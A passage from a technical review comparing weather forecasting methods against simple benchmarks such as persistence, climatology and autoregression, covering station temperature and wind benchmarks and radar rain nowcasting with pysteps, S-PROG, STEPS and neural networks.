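Sensor noise doesn't explain this, because persistence copies the noise in the last reading into the forecast, so noise hurts it more than a method that averages several readings. The garden's thermometer was erratic, with readings from 3 to 57 °C in a shaded box. The gap between the two forecasts nearly disappears in RMSE, which a few big jumps dominate, at 4.70 against 4.51 °C.

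The two wins are also uncertain. Hebishy and colleagues calculated narrow confidence intervals by resampling the test windows. But neighbouring windows share 179 of their 180 minutes, and the test lasted about three days, so there were far fewer independent cases than windows.

A short record can't explain the next case. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SST subseasonal-to-seasonal forecasting*, trained a network called WDFormer on almost 24 years of daily sea surface temperature at five places in the tropical Pacific. It reads the previous 365 days. The table gives the RMSE in °C, averaged over the five places and over all days up to the stated one. The last column is an estimate from the error formulas:

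| Days ahead | WDFormer | Persistence | Climatology | Mixture (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.906 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.907 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.403 | 0.452 | 0.914 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 0.471 | 0.613 | 0.922 | 0.58 |
| 90 | 0.515 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.69 |

WDFormer does worse than the benchmarks at 7 days, about as well at 15 and better from 30. At 30 days it beats persistence by 11% and the mixture by about 8%. Chen and colleagues also tested five other networks, and at 7 days none of the six beat persistence at any of the five places.

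The sea changes slowly. The errors of persistence and climatology imply an average autocorrelation of about 0.96 over the first seven days, roughly that of air temperature over one hour. There is so little change to predict that even a small error in reproducing today's value outweighs what a network can gain by anticipating tomorrow's. How hard persistence is to beat therefore depends on the lead time relative to how long the series stays correlated, not on the lead time in hours.

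### DLinear is a linear autoregression

One of the five other networks was DLinear, which also appears in many station benchmarks. It was designed to show that a very simple model could rival the much larger networks popular at the time, and it is effectively a direct autoregressive model.

DLinear takes the last $L$ readings as a column $\mathbf{x}$ and smooths them with a moving average, which we can write as a matrix $\mathbf{M}$. It multiplies the smooth part by one table of weights, $\mathbf{W}_S$, and the remainder by another, $\mathbf{W}_R$, then adds the results:

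$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_S\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{W}_R(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}) = \left[\mathbf{W}_R + (\mathbf{W}_S-\mathbf{W}_R)\mathbf{M}\right]\mathbf{x}$$

The expression in brackets is a single matrix of weights with one row for each lead time, so each forecast is a weighted sum of the last $L$ readings plus a constant. A plain AR($L$) model with direct forecasts can represent the same forecasts without splitting the series into two parts.

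On the sea temperatures, DLinear's average RMSE at 7 days was 0.355 °C, 45% higher than persistence's. A well-fitted DLinear should rarely do much worse than persistence because, like any autoregressive model, it includes persistence as a special case.

DLinear's bad scores are probably due to the way it is fitted. The Yule-Walker equations and least squares solve for the best weights exactly. Neural network software improves the weights in small steps and stops early, and the number of steps it needs grows with the condition number of the correlation matrix. The condition number is very large for daily sea temperatures, which barely change from one day to the next. A bad DLinear score is therefore weak evidence against linear autoregression, and a forecaster should fit the AR benchmark with an exact method.

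### The large station benchmarks of 2026

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *M2Weather*, compared 16 models on hourly data from 2017 to 2021 for 176 French, 983 European and 2,504 worldwide stations. Each model uses 48 hours of temperature, humidity, pressure and wind speed to forecast the next 72 hours. The comparison does not include persistence, climatology, a fitted AR model or a VAR, so DLinear is the closest to a classical benchmark.

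The table shows mean square errors after scaling each variable by its overall mean and standard deviation, averaged over the four variables and all 72 hours:

| Model | Information used | France | Europe | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | own past | 0.498 | 0.448 | 0.451 |
| PatchTST | own past | 0.391 | 0.347 | 0.354 |
| Timer-XL | other variables at the station | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.318 |
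| CDPNet | other stations | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.299 |
| HiSTGNN | other variables and stations | 0.308 | 0.291 | 0.296 |

The best network's squared error is 34% to 38% lower than DLinear's, which makes its RMSE about 20% lower. For French temperature alone the squared error falls by 54%, and for French wind by 25%. Adding stations seems to help more than adding variables, but each row is a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate either effect.

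These margins overstate what the best networks would gain over a properly built AR model. Li and colleagues gave DLinear one set of 6,912 weights for every station and all four variables. Past values help predict wind for only hours but pressure for days, so no single set can suit both. DLinear also used the raw series, with only two days of readings to learn the daily cycle from.

PatchTST shared its weights in the same way and had the same information, but its squared error in France was 22% lower. Part of that difference may come from real nonlinearity and part from easier fitting, and nobody can separate the two without an exactly fitted AR model.

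The paper's correction step supports this reading. Li and colleagues adjust a finished forecast with a regression that has at most seven coefficients for each variable and lead time. The coefficients rescale the forecast, as the weight in the mixture does, and add terms from other variables and nearby stations. The adjustment lowered the squared error of every model they applied it to. The reduction was 7% to 9% for DLinear and, in France, 19% for Moirai, a pre-trained network used without further training.

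Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WxFM-XL*, start from pre-trained networks and add a small correction that shares errors between stations. They tested this method over 24 and 96 hours on 3,570 stations in the Chinese province of Hunan, 234 in France and 3,850 worldwide. It had the lowest squared error in all 16 comparisons. On the four French wind tests, its error was 8% to 13% lower than that of the best network designed for stations. The comparisons did not include persistence, climatology, an AR model or DLinear.

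That omission matters because some of the competing models were very weak. The French data cover only 2016, with the first 60% used for training and the last 30% for testing, so the networks were trained on January to early August and tested on mid-September to December. CDPNet, which ranked second in France in the previous table after three years of training, came last here on temperature. Its squared error over 96 hours was 83.8. If the unit is degrees, as the size of the other scores suggests, that is an RMSE of about 9 °C. Forecasting the average temperature for each month would probably have given a smaller error.

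The winning forecast of French temperature over 24 hours had a mean squared error of 6.5, or an RMSE of 2.5 °C. At Hamburg, the one-weight mixture had a mean squared error of 7.0, averaged over 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours. The places and years differ, so the Hamburg result doesn't show how the mixture would perform in France, but the two errors are close enough that the French comparison should include a one-weight forecast.

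Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StationPDE*, build physics into the network instead. They interpolate the station readings to a continuous map, and the map then evolves for each variable $a$ according to

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial t} = -\mathbf{V}\cdot\nabla a + \kappa\nabla^2 a + R$$

Here $\mathbf{V}$ is the surface wind, so the first term moves the pattern downwind. The second term spreads the pattern out to stand in for the missing upper-air data, and $R$ contains learned corrections. The equation resembles a VAR whose weights on the neighbours change with the wind, as in the best model at Stateline.

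The transport term also shows why data from neighbouring stations only sometimes improve a forecast. A wind of 5 m/s covers 18 km in an hour, the average distance between neighbouring Swiss weather stations. If the temperature varies by 1 °C per 100 km, this wind changes the temperature at a station by only 0.18 °C in that hour. At a front with a contrast of 5 °C over 50 km and a wind of 10 m/s, the change is 3.6 °C. Most hours are like the first case, so persistence remains competitive on average.

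*StationPDE* reports a mean square error about 9.6% lower than that of the strongest competing method, or about 5% lower in RMSE. Li and colleagues could not include it in their comparison because its code was not public.

The table lists the reference forecasts in the papers of this section whose full line-up of rivals is described above:

| Paper | Persistence | Climatology | Linear autoregression |
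|---|---|---|---|
| Voyant and colleagues | yes | yes | mixture and ARTU |
| Zambon and colleagues | last value and yesterday's | no | no |
| Hebishy and colleagues | last value and yesterday's | no | no |
| Chen and colleagues | last value | yes | DLinear |
| Li and colleagues | no | no | DLinear |
| *WxFM-XL* | no | no | no |

None of the station comparisons includes a vector autoregressive (VAR) benchmark. The two largest, with thousands of stations each, also omit a persistence forecast, although it would take one line of code.

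### The hard hours for each variable

The most demanding simple forecast changes with the variable and the lead time. The last column gives the reduction in error that a more elaborate method achieved against it, using RMSE except where the table says otherwise:

| Variable | Lead time | Hardest simple forecast | Gain of a better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 15 minutes | clear-sky persistence | none in these tests |
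| Sunshine | 1 hour | average of four simple forecasts | 2–3% (neural network, Ajaccio) |
| Temperature | 6 hours | mixture | 19% (regression, Hamburg) |
| Temperature | average of 24 hours | mixture | about 25% in MAE (neural network, Switzerland, estimate) |
| Wind speed | 1 hour | mixture | about 7% (VAR, American cities, estimate) |
| Wind speed | 6 hours | mixture | about 16% (VAR, American cities, estimate) |
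| Wind components | average of 24 hours | climatology or mixture | 11–21% in MAE (neural network, Switzerland, estimate) |

No paper here compares a good model with anomaly persistence or the mixture for temperature in the first hour. The closest evidence is the 3% gap between persistence and the mixture at Nancy, and the Egyptian network that did worse than its benchmark. For humidity at one hour, the only evidence is that Egyptian result, which comes from three test days and so is weak evidence about humidity elsewhere.

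Persistence is a more misleading benchmark for wind than for any other variable. At Nancy it is barely better than the long-term average after one hour, so a large gain over persistence at six or twelve hours is easy to achieve. The long-term average is hard to beat there because a station's own past holds almost no information about its wind five hours later. Beating it at those lead times requires data from upwind stations or a weather model, and in the Swiss results the weather model becomes the better source at about twelve hours.

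## How hard the benchmarks are to beat for rain on radar images

A weather radar maps the rain over a whole region every five to ten minutes, and much of the change at any one place comes from the rain moving. A shower 10 km across that travels at 40 km/h passes over a street in 15 minutes, though the shower may last an hour. For radar images, persistence is therefore a stronger benchmark when it shifts the last image along with the rain's motion than when it leaves the image in place.

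### Leaving the image in place or moving it

*Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms* (Erickson, McGovern and Hill, 2026) defines two forms of persistence. Eulerian, or unmoved, persistence uses the present image as the forecast for every later time. Lagrangian, or moving, persistence assumes that the image changes only because the rain moves.

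Germann and Zawadzki, in *Predictability of Precipitation as a Function of Scale from Large-Scale Radar Composites*, summarise the method they published in 2002 for comparing unmoved persistence, which leaves the latest radar image in place, with moving persistence, which shifts it along the estimated motion. They correlate both forecasts with later radar images. In their example, from 30 July 1998 in North America, the correlation fell below 0.37 after about 4 hours for unmoved persistence and 7 hours for moving persistence. Removing features shorter than 64 km from the image before moving it extended the 7 hours to 8.

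These limits are generous because climatology already beats persistence once the correlation is below 0.5. The rain in this example also covered about 600,000 km², so even the unmoved image overlapped the later one for hours. In *Predictability of Precipitation Patterns*, Zawadzki and colleagues (1994) studied 11 radar patterns and found that moving persistence lost all skill after 40 to 112 minutes.

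### Estimating the motion

If rain only moves, the rain rate $R$ at a point changes because rain of a different intensity arrives from next door. With $u$ and $v$ for the eastward and northward speeds,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial t} + u\frac{\partial R}{\partial x} + v\frac{\partial R}{\partial y} = 0$$

Suppose the rain rate rises by 2 mm/h per kilometre towards the east and does not vary from north to south. If the rate at one pixel falls by 6 mm/h in five minutes, the rain has moved 3 km east, a speed of 36 km/h. Northward motion would not change the rate at that pixel, so the forecaster also has to use neighbouring pixels. The Lucas-Kanade method assumes that all pixels in a small window move together and finds their eastward and northward speeds, $u$ and $v$, by least squares. Variational echo tracking fits one smooth motion field to the whole image, and DARTS uses the Fourier transform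 of nine images.

The choice among the three methods matters little. In *Pysteps*, Nerini, Pérez Hortal and colleagues compared them on Swiss and American rain and found that their accuracy differed by less than 2%. Many national weather services use pysteps, the open-source Python library presented in that paper, as a reference, according to *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (2025).

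To make the forecast, pysteps traces each pixel back along the motion field to where its rain comes from and copies the value from that point. It interpolates only once, at the end of the path, because interpolating at every step would blur the image. Some paths lead outside the radar's coverage, which leaves a blank margin that grows with lead time. A fair comparison has to exclude that margin for every method.

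Moving persistence resembles a very sparse VAR. The Swiss radar grid has 710 × 640 = 454,400 pixels, so a VAR with one lag would have about 206 billion weights. Moving persistence sets almost all of them to zero and forecasts each pixel by putting a weight of 1 on the location upstream of it.

Extrapolating radar images cannot forecast storms forming, growing or dying. It also usually treats the motion as two-dimensional, although rain at different heights can move differently. *Assessing the Utility of Volumetric Motion Fields for Radar-based Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) examines this simplification. Even so, Nerini and colleagues cite several studies in which extrapolation typically beats numerical weather models for the first two to five hours.

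### An autoregressive model for each scale

Large rain areas last for hours and small cells for minutes, so one weight for the whole image would be too small for the former and too large for the latter. In 2003 Alan Seed published S-PROG (Spectral Prognosis), which gives each size of feature its own AR(2) model. STEPS, the Short-Term Ensemble Prediction System, added random noise in 2006. Pysteps includes both. The procedure for S-PROG is:

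1. Convert the rain rates to decibels, $10\log_{10}R$, because a few very large values would otherwise dominate. Dry pixels get −15, which corresponds to about 0.03 mm/h.
2. Estimate the motion and shift the two previous images along it, so that all three images line up.
3. Split each image with a Fourier transform into six to eight layers, each holding features of a certain size, and scale every layer to mean 0 and variance 1.
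4. For each layer, correlate the latest image with each of the two earlier ones, pixel by pixel. This gives $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, and the two-lag Yule-Walker formulas turn them into weights.
5. Apply the weights repeatedly to each layer, add the layers together, shift the result along the motion and convert it back to mm/h.

The correlations in step 4 are averages over pixels, so three images are enough and the method needs no long record. Take two invented layers from images five minutes apart. A layer of features a few kilometres wide has correlations of 0.60 and 0.30, which give weights of 0.656 and −0.094. A layer of features more than 100 km wide has correlations of 0.99 and 0.975, which give 1.244 and −0.256. The models then imply these correlations with the present image:

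| Minutes ahead | 5 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small features | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Large features | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The forecast loses almost all of its small features within half an hour but still has most of the large pattern after two hours. It is again a mixture of persistence and climatology, with a separate weight for each size of feature.

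Small-scale detail in real rain can become unpredictable even faster. Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting*, found that in ten thunderstorm events over Belgium, the error for features smaller than 5 or 6 km was at its maximum from the start of the forecast. In ten events of widespread steady rain, this was true for features up to 9 or 10 km.

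Letting the detail fade matters far more than the choice of motion method. Two hours ahead, S-PROG had a mean absolute error about 40% lower than plain moving persistence on ten Swiss events and about 20% lower on the American ones. On the Swiss events, its critical success index (CSI), which is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, was also about 20% higher. A new model with a 20% lower error than plain moving persistence at two hours may therefore be no better than S-PROG.

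### Why the order stays at two

Pysteps allows any number of lags, but forecasters rarely use more than two. Nerini and colleagues give three reasons. It is hard to guarantee that a longer model is stationary and does not oscillate. Errors in the estimated motion also degrade the correlations at higher lags. An error of 6 km/h puts an image from 15 minutes ago 1.5 km out of place, enough to ruin the correlation of small cells. Finally, two lags usually describe the loss of predictability well for about two hours. On ten Finnish events, the AR(2) correlations matched the measured ones almost exactly for features up to 35 km and were slightly too high for larger features.

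The Akaike criterion would help little here. If each pixel of the Swiss grid counts as a case, the threshold for a partial autocorrelation is only 0.002, so almost any lag would pass. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the real number of cases is much smaller, but unknown.

The weights should come from the latest images. Nerini and colleagues found that large features lasted longer in a tropical cyclone than in severe thunderstorms over Sydney, and that lifetimes also varied within each event. Some of their estimates were erratic, so they suggest smoothing the weights over time.

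### Putting the heavy rain back

Fading lowers the average error by removing the heaviest rain. Suppose a storm core has rain of 40 mm/h, or 16 decibels, with 10 decibels from the large features and 6 from the small ones. Once the small features have faded, the forecast is 10 decibels, or 10 mm/h. This is the wrong forecast for a flood warning, much as the mixture is a poor benchmark for severe frost.

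STEPS replaces the lost variation with random noise. At each step, the noise in a layer has the variance that the AR(2) model leaves unexplained. In the example, this is 0.63 for the small features and 0.02 for the large ones, so the noise changes the detail quickly and the broad pattern slowly. A Fourier filter gives the noise the same spatial texture as the latest image, so a rain band stays a band. STEPS also randomly varies the motion, keeps the noise from producing rain far from existing rain, and adjusts the rain rates to the distribution in the latest image. Repeating the forecast with new noise produces an ensemble.

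The noise restores the amount of heavy rain but does not predict where it will fall. Bonte and colleagues tested this by building artificial ensembles with the same rain rates and texture as the real ones but with the differences between members placed at random. The artificial ensembles scored almost as well as STEPS and almost as well as LDCast, a generative neural network that Bonte and colleagues ran without retraining it on Belgian data.

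For the Swiss events, pysteps probabilities were reliable for two to three hours for any rain above 0.1 mm/h, but only for about 45 minutes for rain above 5 mm/h. The most common failure was missing a new storm in every ensemble member.

### A neural network against an unmoved image

Many neural rain forecasts still use unmoved persistence as their reference. Sunil, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net*, trained a network on four months of radar data from Mumbai. Its input is a single radar scan, which includes how fast the rain moves towards or away from the radar, and it forecasts the next 90 minutes. The errors are in dBZ, a logarithmic measure of the radar echo on which 5 dBZ is about a factor of two in rain rate. The last column is an estimate from the error formula for the mixture, which here shrinks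 the unmoved image towards its average:

| Minutes ahead | Persistence, RMSE | Network, RMSE | Persistence, correlation | Network, correlation | Mixture, RMSE (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 31 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| 54 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| 85 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4.9 |

The network's error is 47% larger than that of persistence at 7.5 minutes, equal at about half an hour and 13% smaller at 85 minutes. The network would not match the mixture until about 54 minutes, and would be about 4% better at 85 minutes.

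Neither reference forecast in the table moves the rain. The paper doesn't define its persistence, but it treats extrapolation along the motion as a separate method, which it compares with the network only on how much fine detail each forecast keeps. Extrapolation generally kept more. The paper gives no RMSE for extrapolation, so we can't tell whether the network beats the benchmark that matters. Erickson and colleagues cite a 2020 evaluation by Imhoff and others in which pysteps did better than unmoved persistence, so the crossover against extrapolation would probably come later than 31 minutes.

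The network also forecast less of the heavy rain at longer lead times. For echoes of at least 30 dBZ, or roughly 3 mm/h, it forecast 72% of the observed area at 7.5 minutes and 49% at 90 minutes.

An Italian neural network beat even a reference forecast that moves the rain, five minutes ahead, so Sunil and colleagues' claim that no learned model can improve on persistence at the first step is too strong.

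### Neural forecasts against pysteps

In *IRENE*, Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2026) trained the neural network of that name on Italian radar images at 1 km resolution. They compared it with STEPS from pysteps, which they ran with six layers, two lags and the same 30 minutes of past images. Both produced ten-member ensembles. IRENE's CRPS was lower at every lead time up to two hours. At two hours it was 0.548 mm/h, against 0.64 for STEPS, a skill score of 0.14. The mean absolute error of IRENE's ensemble average was also lower throughout.

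The trade-off is that IRENE's images are blurred. After two hours, features of about 16 km had only a sixteenth of the observed variance, whereas STEPS kept at least half. Camilletti and colleagues therefore trained a second version that was penalized when another network could distinguish its images from real ones. This version had almost the same CRPS, 0.549, but too much fine detail at long lead times, with about ten times the observed variance at 4 km. Its mean absolute error was worse than that of STEPS from about 110 minutes onward. STEPS is still the best of these methods for a sharp picture in the first half hour.

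In 2021 DeepMind published DGMR, a generative network trained on British radar images. It forecast rain 90 minutes ahead with sharper ensembles than earlier networks. Camilletti and colleagues ran it on Italian rain without retraining. At five minutes DGMR's mean absolute error was 0.58 mm/h, against 0.32 to 0.37 for the other methods, including STEPS. By 90 minutes DGMR had the lowest error because it had damped the rain so much, but its CRPS was the worst at every lead time. Pysteps estimates its weights from the current images, so it does not have this problem when used in a new country.

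Neural networks have gained most in forecasting heavy rain further ahead. In *MW-Nowcast*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) forecast six hours ahead in the United States, Europe and China. Their model predicts the broad pattern once and then generates several versions of the local detail around it. They tested it on 4,000 mostly severe cases per region, counting a forecast of heavy rain as correct if it matched observed heavy rain within a neighbourhood of 10 km by 10 km. The model's CSI was higher than that of pysteps at every lead time in all three regions for rain above 16, 32 and 64 mm/h. Above 64 mm/h, the CSI of pysteps and the other competing methods was close to zero after about three hours.

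However, the new model's scores are also low at that range. In the United States, its CSI for rain above 64 mm/h was 0.160 at two hours, 0.085 at four and 0.032 at six. The six-hour score means about 3 hits for every 97 misses and false alarms. The two-hour result is more impressive, because a benchmark that has reached zero is easy to beat.

In the same test, pysteps had a better CRPS in all three regions than NowcastNet, a strong generative network from 2023. NowcastNet was designed for three-hour forecasts, and Wang and colleagues had retrained it to forecast six hours ahead. The CRPS counts every pixel equally, including the many with little rain, so it rewards cautious forecasts more than the CSI for heavy rain does.

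Ensemble size also affects these comparisons. The usual CRPS formula includes comparisons of each member with itself, which understates the spread. For a well-calibrated ensemble of $K$ members, this raises the score by a fraction $1/K$ on average, or 25% for the four members that Wang and colleagues gave each ensemble method, 10% for ten and 2% for 48. Pysteps can produce 48 members for the next hour in about two minutes on four processor cores, so there is little practical reason to run it with only four. Larger ensembles would help the networks too, so a fair test would give each method as many members as it can compute before the next radar image arrives.
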